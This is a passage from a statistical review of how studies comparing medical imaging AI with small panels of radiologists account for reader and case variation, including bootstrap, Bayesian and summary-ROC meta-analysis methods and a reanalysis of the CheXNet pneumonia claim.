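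A parametric bootstrap needs no formula for the degrees of freedom. The analyst fits the model with β₁ set to zero and uses the estimated variances to simulate thousands of studies, each with new readers and new cases. The analyst then fits the full model to each simulated study. The p-value is the share of simulated studies whose test statistic is at least as large as the one from the real study.

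The bootstrap accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a variance from four readers, but it treats the fitted σ_u as the true value. If the estimate was zero, which is when a correction is most needed, all the simulated readers are equally skilled and the p-value is no more conservative than that of a fixed-reader test.

The nonparametric bootstrap described in Song and colleagues' review instead resamples the study's actual readers and cases. They caution that it may misstate the variance when a study has too few of either. With four readers, the bootstrap's estimate of the variance due to readers is on average a quarter too low, because the resampled readers vary around the average of those four rather than the average of the profession.

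### Priors on the reader variance

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of a parameter is before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. A prior on σ_u can make values near zero unlikely, which keeps the model from reducing to a fixed-reader analysis. With four readers, the prior will strongly influence the answer, so the analyst has to justify it with other evidence.

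*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often one fixed AI system would agree with a pathologist outside the study. Five readers had marked 1,144 cell nuclei on slides from five patients, with and without suggestions from another algorithm. The prior for the standard deviation between readers was the positive half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its median, 0.67 on the log-odds scale, would correspond to nearly 8 points of sensitivity in the earlier example. For each draw from the posterior, Olayinka averaged over the possible skills of a new reader, a step that Song and colleagues say some investigators skip.

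The result depended much more on the structure of the model than on its priors. A model that left out the AI's answers when estimating which nuclei were hard to detect put agreement without suggestions at 52.8% (95% interval 52.2% to 53.5%). A model that assumed nuclei hard for the AI tended to be hard for the readers too gave 57.9% (56.7% to 59.1%). Changing the priors moved the second estimate by only about half a point.

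Olayinka then tested both models on 800 simulated datasets, 100 for each of eight ways their assumptions might be wrong. The first model's 95% intervals for agreement never contained the true value in three scenarios. The second model's intervals contained it at least 93% of the time in six scenarios. A prior on reader variance thus gives little protection if the model is wrong about how the AI's errors relate to the readers' errors.

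The Bayesian intervals also leave out the uncertainty from sampling nuclei and patients, which Olayinka's models hold fixed. Gallas's iMRMC software treats both readers and cases as samples. For the change in agreement between the two reading conditions, it gave an interval 4.6 points wide, compared with 0.4 points from the first Bayesian model.

Jacobs, Steffen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies*, designed their models for small panels. In their example, four junior radiologists looked for COVID-19 pneumonia in 83 patients who had it and 129 who did not, with and without software that removes the ribs from the X-ray. The outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

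| Prior for the software's effect | Estimated gain (points) | 95% interval | Probability of any gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 2.7 | −7.5 to 12.8 | 0.70 |
| Weakly informative | 0.5 | −13.8 to 14.8 | 0.52 |
| Diffuse | 0.5 | −17.1 to 17.0 | 0.53 |

The informative prior put most of its probability on the software helping, and this accounts for most of the estimated gain. In a comparison of AI with clinicians, a prior on the effect itself (β₁) is much harder to defend than a prior on how much readers differ (σ_u). To guard against false significance, an analyst can use an informative prior for σ_u and leave β₁ nearly unconstrained. A weak prior on β₁, centered on zero, also keeps the estimate finite when the algorithm makes no errors.

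The model behind this table uses each radiologist's total number of right answers. It estimated a large spread between readers, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 19 points in sensitivity. A second model used the individual answers, 664 of them for the positive cases, and gave much narrower intervals. For most decision thresholds in the middle range, it gave a probability above 0.9 that the software raised sensitivity, compared with roughly 0.7 from the first model.

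Jacobs and colleagues attribute the second model's narrower intervals to the larger number of observations, but the model also omits the variation that matters most with four readers. It has random effects for cases and for reader-case combinations, but none for a reader's overall skill or for how much a reader gains from the software. Its results barely changed with different priors, but this is not reassuring because none of those priors applied to differences in readers' overall skill.

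In simulations with 2 to 1,000 readers, Jacobs and colleagues found that their first model estimated the software's effect more accurately than a simple linear regression when there were few readers and they varied a lot. This was particularly true with the informative prior, which agreed well with the effect built into the simulated data. They did not simulate software with no effect, so the results don't show how often the model would find a benefit that isn't there.

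A simpler way to use outside evidence is to repeat the analysis with the standard deviation between readers fixed at each of several plausible values. If the true value is 8 points, as in the invented study, fixing it at 6 gives an error rate of 8%, and fixing it at 12 gives about 1%. The p-values for the AI's 9-point lead over four radiologists are as follows.

| Assumed standard deviation between readers (points) | p-value |
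|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.21 |

The lead is significant only if radiologists differ by less than about 4.5 points. Four readers are too few to tell whether they do, but it's unlikely, because the larger mammography studies suggest a difference closer to 8 points.

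## Treating each reader as a study in a meta-analysis

A mixed-effects model for yes-or-no readings needs every reader's answer on every case, which few papers publish. Many do publish a plot with one point per clinician. In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer proposed treating each reader as a study and analyzing these points with meta-analysis, the family of methods for combining the results of separate studies.

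The analyst enters a two-by-two table for each reader, counting the cancers found and missed and the healthy patients correctly and incorrectly classified. Software then fits a summary ROC (SROC) curve through the readers' points, and the analyst compares the area under it with the AI's AUC. Oakden-Rayner had tried several other ways of fitting a curve to clinicians' results before Palmer asked, "isn't this just meta-analysis?" The paper was still a preprint when Oakden-Rayner included it in a doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021).

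The proposal corrects a bias in how most papers average their readers, and it includes reader variation in the confidence interval. The bias correction is more reliable than the interval.

### Why the average reader falls inside the curve

Suppose one radiologist has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, and another has 60% and 90%. Their average is 75% on both measures. But the two may be equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones and differ only in how readily they call a patient sick. If so, their results lie on the same ROC curve.

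To draw that curve, assume that suspicion follows a normal distribution among sick patients and another, equally wide, among healthy ones. The distance between the two distributions, in standard deviations, is

Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity) = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53

for both radiologists, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A radiologist with the same ability and a threshold halfway between theirs would have a sensitivity and specificity of Φ(1.53/2), or 78%. The "average reader" at 75% is 3 points worse on both measures.

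An AI's curve can pass through this gap. If it passes through the point where sensitivity and specificity are both 76.5%, the AI beats the average reader even though both radiologists are better than it is. At the first radiologist's specificity of 60%, the AI would find 88% of cancers, compared with the radiologist's 90%. At the second's specificity of 90%, it would find 56%, compared with 60%. The paper *Human Versus Machine* (2021) explains that the average of a set of points always lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains them, so comparing that average with the AI's curve puts the humans at a disadvantage.

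More cases or more readers won't reduce the bias from averaging, which depends on how much the readers' thresholds differ. Two radiologists with sensitivity and specificity of (85%, 70%) and (70%, 85%) average 77.5% on each measure. The ROC curve through both points passes through (78.2%, 78.2%), so the bias is less than a percentage point. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of papers comparing AI with humans reported averages of this kind.

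Much of the bias comes from averaging percentages. If the analyst averages the log odds instead, the two radiologists at (90%, 60%) and (60%, 90%) have an average of 79% on both measures, close to the curve. The two kinds of average differ in the same way as a typical reader and the average over readers in a logistic mixed-effects model.

The 75% average is right for some purposes. If patients are equally likely to see either radiologist, 75% of cancers will be found and 75% of healthy patients will be cleared. If half the patients are sick and a missed cancer matters as much as a false alarm, inconsistent thresholds harm patients, because each radiologist errs on 25% of them while the AI, at its middle threshold, errs on 23.5%. An SROC curve leaves out this harm. But the average is misleading as a measure of skill, which is how papers use it when they plot it beside the AI's ROC curve.

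### Two models for the curve

The bivariate model describes sensitivity and specificity together. Let A_j be the log odds of reader j's true sensitivity and B_j the log odds of the true specificity. Across readers,

(A_j, B_j) ~ bivariate normal with means μ_A and μ_B, variances σ_A² and σ_B², and correlation ρ

and the numbers of right answers follow binomial distributions given those true values. The correlation is negative when readers gain sensitivity at the expense of specificity. According to Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies*, van Houwelingen and colleagues proposed the approach and Reitsma and colleagues adapted it for diagnostic tests. An equivalent model by Rutter and Gatsonis gives each study an accuracy and a threshold, plus a shape parameter that all the studies share. Either way, the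 model has five parameters.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used a simpler one, the proportional hazards model, in the R package mada. Doebler, Holling and Sousa-Pinto, in *Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Accuracy with mada*, give its curve as

sensitivity = (1 − specificity)^θ

The area under this curve is 1/(1 + θ), so a smaller θ means a better reader. A reader with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a θ of log 0.8 / log 0.2, or 0.139, and an area of 0.88. The name is borrowed from survival analysis because the logarithms of sensitivity and of the false-positive rate stay in proportion at every threshold.

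Charoensawat, Böhning and colleagues (2014), in *Meta-analysis and meta-modelling for diagnostic problems*, describe a version with random effects:

log θ_j = β + δ_j + ε_j

Here β describes the typical reader, δ_j is the reader's departure from it, with variance τ², and ε_j is the error from a limited number of cases. With m positive cases, n healthy ones, sensitivity p and false-positive rate u, the variance of ε_j is approximately

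(1 − p)/(m p (log p)²) + (1 − u)/(n u (log u)²)

For the reader with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, tested on 75 positive and 75 healthy cases, this gives a standard error of 0.03 for the area of 0.88.

The interval for the typical reader accounts for true differences between readers through τ². The model has only two parameters to estimate, so it suits a small panel better than a model with five. But the analyst must assume a fixed shape for every reader's curve, and the data can't test that shape. As Charoensawat and colleagues point out, infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so any model with one parameter per study fits each study perfectly.

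### The reanalyses

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied the method to several heavily cited studies. For most, they estimated each reader's sensitivity and specificity by eye from the published figures. The table gives two of the results, with 95% intervals where available.

| Study | Readers | AI's AUC | Area under the readers' SROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteva and colleagues, skin cancer | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
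| MRNet, any abnormality on knee MRI | Radiologists and orthopedic surgeons | 0.937 (0.895 to 0.980) | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |

Esteva and colleagues asked the dermatologists whether they would biopsy each lesion, and plotted their average sensitivity and specificity inside the AI's curve. The SROC analysis instead puts the dermatologists ahead of the AI. Using the SROC curve as a guide, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer judged only four of the 22 dermatologists to be worse than the supposed average. The evidence that the AI beat dermatologists therefore looks weak, though an SROC area of 0.97 based on points read off a plot is not strong evidence that dermatologists beat the AI.

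MRNet's developers had found no significant difference between the AI and the clinicians, and the reanalysis agreed with them.

The breast screening study by McKinney and colleagues suits meta-analysis better. The reanalysis used the yes-or-no decisions of radiologists who had each read a different set of mammograms, some much larger than others. The average point fell below the 95% region around the SROC curve. Only a few radiologists did worse than the average, and they had read an even smaller share of the mammograms. A simple average gives every radiologist equal weight, whereas the meta-analysis gives more weight to those who read more mammograms.

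Tschandl and colleagues supplied their raw data, so no one had to read points off a plot. Their 301 readers, whose experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years, each classified 28 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. A plot of 301 points is unreadable, but a separate SROC curve for each level of experience makes the groups easy to compare. Again, the average points lay well below the curves.

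With only 28 images each, many readers will have no false negatives or no false positives. If 14 of the images are malignant, a reader with a true sensitivity of 90% finds all of them 23% of the time. The log odds of the observed sensitivity are then infinite, and mada adds 0.5 to the counts by default, which turns 14 out of 14 into 97%. Takwoingi and colleagues warn that this correction biases accuracy downward, so these curves may still underestimate the dermatologists' accuracy.

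The reanalysis of CheXNet, with its small panel and few positive cases, gave a much wider interval than the others.

### Readers who share their cases

Separate studies recruit separate patients, so a run of easy cases in one doesn't affect another. In most reader studies the readers share their cases, so a meta-analysis can't detect luck that raises all their scores together. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer write that the method "automatically takes both elements of variation into account", meaning readers and cases. This is true when the case sets are separate, as McKinney's are. In a footnote to a blog post on the paper, Oakden-Rayner concedes that a single set of cases makes the variance between cases artificially low.

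The MRNet intervals suggest how much uncertainty this method leaves out. The AI's interval is 0.085 wide and the readers' is 0.032, although both read the same scans. The variance of the readers' average is therefore only about a seventh of the AI's, which is roughly what seven readers with separate test sets would give. If readers' scores have a correlation of 0.4, as in the invented study, averaging any number of them leaves at least 40% of the variance of a single score. The comparison is rough because the two areas come from different formulas.

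In the invented study with four readers and 75 positive cases, a random-effects meta-analysis gives the readers' average sensitivity a standard error of 4.4 points instead of the correct 5.3, because it uses S²/J alone. The effect of this underestimate on a comparison with the AI depends on how the analyst treats the AI's score.

| Treatment of the AI's score | Standard error used, 4 readers (points) | True standard error (points) | Error rate, 4 readers | Error rate, 22 readers |
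|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 4.4 | 5.7 | 13% | 36% |
| Estimate from separate cases | 6.4 | 5.7 | 3% | 2% |

Checking whether the AI's score lies outside the readers' interval becomes less reliable as the panel grows. With 22 readers, as in Esteva's study, the interval is narrow, but the readers' average could still be several points off because of which cases were in the test set. Giving the AI its own standard error, as if it had read different patients, makes the test too cautious. An easy or hard set of cases affects both the AI's score and the readers' average, and ignoring this overstates the uncertainty in the gap between them by more than the meta-analysis understates the uncertainty in the readers' average.

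The same difficulty arises when researchers pool whole studies. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2026) combined studies in which the same readers read the same scans with and without AI. None of the studies reported the correlations that a proper analysis requires, and the paper warns that its intervals are probably too narrow. They could instead be too wide, since treating paired readings as independent inflates the standard error of the difference.

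### Beyond the readers' own thresholds

Clinicians work in a small part of the range of thresholds that an AUC covers, and the statistical model extrapolates the rest of the curve. The table shows the AUC estimated from a single reader's results under the proportional hazards curve and under the symmetric normal curve.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Area, proportional hazards | Area, symmetric normal |
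|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 86% | 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The two radiologists from the averaging example have equal skill under the normal curve but differ by 0.08 under the proportional hazards curve, which gives higher estimates for readers who answer "yes" readily. Their difference in threshold then appears as a difference in skill and inflates τ². Nobody can tell from two points which curve is right.

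The curves differ most in regions with no readers' results. A proportional hazards curve with an area of 0.97, like the one for Esteva's dermatologists, has a sensitivity of 95% at a specificity of 80%, and 87% at a specificity of 99%. The symmetric normal curve with the same sensitivity at 80% specificity has a sensitivity of only 57% at 99% specificity.

Doebler and colleagues fit both of mada's main models to 14 studies of a questionnaire for alcohol problems. The proportional hazards model gives an area under the curve of 0.922, with a 95% interval from 0.891 to 0.955, and the bivariate model gives 0.887, which is below that interval. The gap of 0.035 is larger than the difference between the AI and the humans in either row of the reanalysis table. By default, mada doesn't draw its curves beyond the range of the data, and it also reports a partial area over the observed false-positive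 rates. The partial area is safer to use for a panel of clinicians, provided the analyst computes the AI's area over the same range.

The opposite confusion arises when readers differ in skill but not in threshold. If one reader has 90% sensitivity and specificity and another has 70% for both, no sensible ROC curve passes through both points, and a regression line through them would slope downward. The proportional hazards model handles this case better because it gives each reader a separate curve, with areas of 0.96 and 0.77. An SROC curve makes most sense when thresholds vary more than skill does, as they seemed to in Beam's mammography data.

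*Human Versus Machine* rejects the idea of a human ROC curve. It argues that a cruder version, which joins the outermost readers to the corners of the plot with straight lines, underestimates humans in parts of the plot where few of them operate. (Oakden-Rayner mentions simulations in which SROC analysis also persistently underestimated performance.) The paper proposes a "dominance table", which lists the AI threshold or individual clinician with the lowest expected cost for each combination of disease prevalence and relative cost of errors.

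This avoids extrapolation, but it brings back the problem of reporting the best of several readers. In the paper's example, one of 15 specialists does better than the AI under certain costs. If 15 specialists all had a true sensitivity of 80% and read the same 60 positive cases, the best observed sensitivity would be about 7 percentage points too high on average. The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't yet handle variance.

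### When the panel is small

Meta-analysts have long had trouble when studies are few, and reader panels are usually small. Doebler and colleagues write that five parameters are clearly too many for "a handful of studies". Takwoingi and colleagues describe two reviews where the bivariate model failed to converge. One covered seven studies of appendicitis and the other covered six studies of wrist fractures. In the fracture review, five of the six studies had 100% sensitivity and all six had 100% specificity. Good readers assessing a few dozen positive cases could easily produce the same pattern.

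Takwoingi and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of 5, 10 and 20 studies and found that simpler models worked when the data were sparse. They suggest modeling sensitivity and specificity separately, each with its own random effect, or keeping the SROC curve but forcing it to be symmetric. The separate models average log odds, which avoids most of the averaging bias.

A model that converges can still give false significance. The standard random-effects method estimates τ² from the studies and then runs a z-test that treats the estimate as exact. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* (Felsch, Beckmann and colleagues, 2022) describes this method's properties as unfavorable with two to four studies. In the invented study, even if each of the four readers had a separate set of 75 positive cases, a z-test of their average sensitivity against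 a known target would have an error rate of about 12%. With ten readers, it would be about 8%.

The Hartung-Knapp correction deals with this. It gives reader j, whose score is y_j, a weight w_j equal to one over the total variance of that score (τ² plus the error from limited cases). If ȳ is the weighted average, the corrected variance is

[Σ w_j (y_j − ȳ)² / (J − 1)] / Σ w_j

The analyst then uses a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. When all readers have the same weight, the formula reduces to S²/J, and the method is an ordinary t-test on the readers' scores. The method restores the 5% error rate in the example above but makes the interval much wider. The output Doebler and colleagues print for the bivariate model uses z-tests, so a user with a small panel has to make the correction separately.

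The Hartung-Knapp method does not account for readers sharing the same cases. Applying it to the AUCs of the nine mammography radiologists, with the software's AUC as the target, is identical to the analysis that held the cases fixed, and gives a p-value of 0.012 instead of 0.32.

### Using the case-by-case answers

The method has since appeared in a major journal. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, compared an AI with five radiologists on 200 hip X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. The AI's AUC was 0.994 (95% interval 0.988 to 0.999), and the area under the radiologists' SROC curve was 0.969 (0.960 to 0.978). The researchers tested the difference with DeLong's method, which has no term for the choice of readers. It is also an odd choice here because it compares ROC curves built from case-by-case ratings, and the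 SROC curve was fitted to five two-by-two tables.

The radiologists chose from four answers, ranging from "definitely fracture" to "no fracture", and the researchers counted only "definitely fracture" as a yes. This raises the readers' specificity, and at high specificity the estimated area under the curve depends heavily on which curve is used. If a typical radiologist in such a study had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 99%, the proportional hazards curve through that point would have an area of 0.97, well below the AI's, while the symmetric normal curve would have an area of 0.99, about the same as the AI's.

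Researchers who run a reader study have the individual answers, not just two-by-two tables, so they can set the AI's threshold separately for each reader to match that reader's specificity on the healthy cases, and then subtract the two sensitivities. For the radiologists at (90%, 60%) and (60%, 90%) and the slightly weaker AI, the differences are 1.7 and 3.5 points, an average of 2.6 points in the radiologists' favor. This approach needs no assumption about the shape of a human ROC curve, and it avoids comparing the AI with an average reader inside the curve. The Obuchowski-Rockette method can then analyze the differences, with a jackknife that resets the thresholds each time it leaves out a case, so that the interval accounts for uncertainty from both the readers and the cases they share. The approach requires enough healthy cases to set the thresholds reliably, especially for readers who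 raise few false alarms.

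## The CheXNet claim reanalysed

On November 14, 2017, a group at Stanford University posted the CheXNet paper. Two days later the university announced that the algorithm could diagnose pneumonia "better than expert radiologists working alone" (Kubota, 2017, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*). An early version of the paper included a plot in which all four radiologists, and their average, fell below the network's ROC curve, but it contained no significance test.

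In the final version that December, Rajpurkar and colleagues changed the figure of merit to F1 and added a bootstrap significance test. They had also corrected a flaw in the earlier scoring that put the radiologists at a disadvantage, according to *Will the computer see you now?*, Gichoya and Borstelmann's summary of an online discussion with the Stanford team in January 2018.

### Four radiologists and 420 X-rays

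The 420 test images came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, which software had labeled for 14 findings by searching the written reports. The researchers sampled at least 50 X-rays with each label, but the labels were too inaccurate to establish how many of the images showed pneumonia. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer put the number at about 60. Oakden-Rayner had compared several hundred labels with the images and judged the pneumonia labels to be 30–40% accurate.

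The readers were four Stanford radiologists with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience. They worked without patient histories and did not know how common each finding was. Their F1 scores for pneumonia were as follows.

| | F1 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 |
| Average of the four | 0.387 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 |

Radiologist 4, the only one to outscore the network, was the panel's specialist in chest imaging.

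The researchers tested the difference with a fixed-reader bootstrap, which resampled the X-rays but not the radiologists. They reported a difference of 0.051, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.084, and called it significant. (The scores in the table give a slightly smaller difference, 0.0485.) But the paper's conclusion was about "practicing radiologists" in general.

### Redoing the test with the readers as a sample

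The published figures are enough to reconstruct a random-reader test approximately. The test uses the subtraction method for comparing one algorithm with a panel, in which the variance of the average difference is S²/J + Cov2.

The four radiologists' scores have a standard deviation of 0.039, so S²/J is 0.039²/4 and variation among readers alone gives a standard error of 0.019. If that were the only uncertainty, the test statistic would be 0.0485/0.019, or 2.5, and the p-value with 3 degrees of freedom would be 0.09.

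The bootstrap interval is 0.079 wide, which implies a case-only standard error of about 0.020 and, if the readers are treated as fixed, a p-value of about 0.016. But S² already includes part of that case variance, so only the shared-case covariance, Cov2, still has to be added. The paper doesn't report Cov2, but it can't reasonably be below zero or above the whole bootstrap variance, so the table shows results for values across that range.

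| Cov2, as a share of the bootstrap variance | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 3 | −0.013 to 0.110 | 0.09 |
| A quarter | 0.022 | 4.9 | −0.008 to 0.105 | 0.08 |
| Half | 0.024 | 7.1 | −0.008 to 0.105 | 0.08 |
| All | 0.028 | 13 | −0.012 to 0.109 | 0.11 |

The p-value barely changes because two effects offset each other. A larger covariance increases the standard error, but it also raises the degrees of freedom, because less of the uncertainty then depends on a spread estimated from four people. Using the reported difference of 0.051 instead of 0.0485 lowers the p-values slightly, to between 0.07 and 0.09. No combination brings the p-value below 0.05.

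If the five scores were equally variable and equally correlated, Cov2 would be 80% of the bootstrap variance and the p-value about 0.095. The true standard deviation between radiologists would then be about 0.034, and a fixed-reader test on a study like this one would have an actual error rate of about 14%.

The reconstruction assumes that the four radiologists are independent draws from a population whose true scores follow a normal distribution, and that the choice of cases affects all four readers' scores in the same way. It also converts the bootstrap interval to a standard error as if the interval were symmetric, although the interval extends 0.046 below the estimate and 0.033 above.

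If Cov2 were close to zero, measurement error alone could explain the whole spread in the four readers' scores. The readers might then be equally skilled, and the fixed-reader p-value of 0.016 would be about right. The original claim of significance depends on assuming this, but four scores are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

The result also depends heavily on Radiologist 4, the specialist. Without Radiologist 4, the standard deviation among the readers falls from 0.039 to 0.014 and the network's lead grows to 0.067. The other three published scores give a p-value below 0.02 for any covariance in the range. A researcher who had decided in advance to compare the network only with general radiologists might therefore have obtained a significant result from a random-reader test. Dropping the specialist after seeing the scores would not be legitimate, and it would also change the remaining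 scores, because Radiologist 4's labels helped to determine them.

### Scored against each other's labels

CheXNet's test set had no independent record of who had pneumonia. In the final version of the paper, the researchers scored each of the five labelers (four radiologists and the network) against each of the other four and averaged the four results. A quarter of every radiologist's score therefore came from treating the network's answers as correct.

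F1 is the same whichever of two sets of labels counts as the truth, since swapping them only swaps precision and recall. The ten pairs of labelers therefore produce just ten F1 values. If M is the network's average F1 with the four radiologists and H is the average over the six pairs of radiologists, then

radiologists' average score = M/4 + 3H/4

Since M is 0.435 and the radiologists' average is 0.3865, H is 0.370. CheXNet's lead therefore means that it agreed with individual radiologists (M) somewhat more than they agreed with one another (H).

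That may be a sign of accuracy. If the radiologists make unrelated mistakes, a network that makes fewer will agree with each of them more often than they agree among themselves. But a network that has learned the radiologists' shared mistakes will also score well, and a radiologist who correctly spots pneumonias that the others miss will score badly. Pneumonia is difficult to score this way because, as Gichoya and Borstelmann explain, it is hard to distinguish on an X-ray from other things that fill the air spaces, and radiologists use words such as "infiltrate" and "consolidation" interchangeably. Two radiologists who saw the same shadow could have chosen different labels from the list of 14.

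Mutual scoring also makes the scores dependent in a way that the subtraction method wasn't designed for, because a different panel would change the network's score as well as the readers'. The variance formula still holds in the simple case where a reader who is better than average by some amount a raises the F1 of every pair they belong to by a. The gap between the network and that reader then shrinks by 3a/4 whoever else is on the panel. But if particular pairs of readers agree unusually well, perhaps because they trained together, the formula counts only a third of the variance this adds, and the true p-value could be higher than in the reconstruction.

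### The comparison of ROC areas

In their reanalysis, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated the area under the four radiologists' summary ROC curve at 0.73 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.83). They compared this with CheXNet's AUC of 0.77 and called the evidence for a meaningful difference "not compelling". The radiologists' simple average was close to the curve, so averaging sensitivity and specificity introduced little bias here, unlike in the skin cancer study.

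The 0.77 may be the wrong figure for the network. It matches the 0.768 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for pneumonia when comparing the network with earlier algorithms, on a much larger test set with text-mined labels. For the 420 X-rays that the radiologists read, the early version of the paper gives an AUC of 0.828. That figure would increase the network's lead over the radiologists from 0.04 to about 0.10 and put the network at the very top of their interval. The interval is approximate, because it comes from points read off a plot and leaves out shared-case covariance. The higher figure would make the reanalysis more favorable to CheXNet, but the interval is still too wide to show that the network was better.

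Both reanalyses leave open whether CheXNet was better than radiologists in general at detecting pneumonia. The intervals in the reconstruction run from about −0.01 to 0.11, so they are compatible with no advantage and with an advantage twice as large as reported.

### CheXNeXt

The Stanford group's next study had a better design. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018), nine radiologists from three institutions (six board-certified and three senior residents) read 420 chest X-rays for 14 findings. Three other radiologists, all chest specialists, determined the reference diagnosis by majority vote, so nobody was scored against the algorithm or another reader. The reference diagnosis was still an opinion based on the same image, without CT scans or laboratory results.

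The readers answered only yes or no, so the researchers fitted one smooth, symmetric ROC curve to the answers of all nine and compared the area under it with the AUC of the new algorithm, CheXNeXt. They calculated confidence intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the X-rays, again keeping the readers fixed. To allow for 14 comparisons, they widened the intervals for the differences from 95% to 99.6%.

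| Finding | Radiologists' AUC | CheXNeXt's AUC | Difference (99.6% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | 0.028 (−0.087 to 0.125) |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.053 (0.003 to 0.101) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.888 | 0.831 | −0.057 (−0.113 to −0.007) |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | −0.133 (−0.236 to −0.055) |
| Fibrosis | 0.897 | 0.806 | −0.091 (−0.198 to 0.016) |

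The pneumonia advantage that made CheXNet famous was no longer significant, even with reader variation left out. The interval included a substantial advantage for either side.

Of the 14 findings, the algorithm was significantly better on atelectasis, and the radiologists were significantly better on cardiomegaly, hiatal hernia and emphysema. Some of these results are fragile. The atelectasis interval implies a case-only standard error of about 0.017. By a rough calculation, the result would lose significance at the corrected threshold if the radiologists' true AUCs had a standard deviation of more than about 0.02, the value for the nine mammography radiologists. The cardiomegaly result would lose significance at almost the same standard deviation, while the hernia result would remain significant up to 0.10.

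Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that CheXNeXt had reached "radiologist-level performance" on 11 findings. It was significantly better than the radiologists on one of these and not significantly different on the other ten. Fibrosis was among the ten, although the algorithm's AUC was 0.091 below the radiologists'. On cardiomegaly, the algorithm's AUC was only 0.057 lower, but it counted as worse because the cardiomegaly estimate was more precise. If a non-significant difference counts as equality, a smaller test set makes it easier for an algorithm to be judged radiologist-level.

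### Larger panels

Later chest X-ray studies recruited more readers. In *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024), 17 readers looked for lung nodules on 140 X-rays, and a chest radiologist set the reference standard using CT scans. The readers' mean AUC was 0.81 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.85). Four of seven commercial products did better, with AUCs from 0.86 to 0.93 and p-values from below 0.001 to 0.04. The other three showed no evidence of a difference. Dividing the 5% threshold by seven to account for the seven comparisons would leave at least one of the four short of significance. Even so, the evidence that some products beat readers is much better than CheXNet's, because the study had more readers and its reference standard didn't depend on rereading the X-ray.

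A large panel of readers doesn't help if the analysis ignores the differences between them. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023) recruited 204 radiologists from 11 countries to read chest X-rays, mammograms and fluorograms, an older kind of chest image. The study reduced the radiologists' ratings of each case to the median, and stated that the analysis did not account for variability between individuals. On chest X-rays, the radiologists' combined ratings had an AUC of 0.97 and the combined output of four AI products had 0.92, a difference that was not significant. But a typical radiologist working alone would probably score lower than 0.97.

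The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* found three studies of standalone AI on chest X-rays. It graded their evidence as low and did not pool the studies because they looked for different conditions and compared the AI with different kinds of reader.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), whose team included Rajpurkar, has the largest panel. In it, 227 radiologists read X-rays drawn from 324 patients, and the reference was the average judgment of five chest specialists. Another Stanford algorithm had an AUC of 0.85 on two broad categories of abnormality, which put it ahead of 78% of the radiologists. Before ranking the radiologists, the researchers moved each one's score towards the overall mean to reduce the effect of luck, since each had read a limited number of cases.

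With so many readers, the choice of readers adds little uncertainty. That source alone gives the 78% a 95% interval of about 73% to 83%. The choice of patients adds more uncertainty because it affects the AI's score and therefore its rank.

The ranking also helps interpret Radiologist 4's higher score in the CheXNet study. If an AI outperforms 78% of radiologists and a researcher recruits four at random, the chance that at least one of them is better than the AI is 1 − 0.78⁴, or 63%. A study with four readers would therefore often include one who scored higher than the network, even if the network were well above average.

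## How published comparisons handle readers and cases

CheXNet's panel of four radiologists was an ordinary size for its time. In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 non-randomized studies that compared a deep learning system with clinicians on medical images, using searches up to June 2019. Half of the studies had four experts or fewer, and at least a quarter had two or fewer. The abstracts of 61 studies described the AI as comparable to the clinicians or better, and only two described it as not superior.

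The median test set had 337 images, and typically about 44% were positive, which suggests around 150 positive cases per study. That is more than CheXNet had, but extra cases make a fixed-reader test less reliable as evidence about other clinicians. If four experts read 150 positive cases and experts' sensitivities have a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the invented study, the test's actual error rate is about 26%. The rate would be nearer 8% for AUCs that vary as little as those of the nine mammography radiologists.

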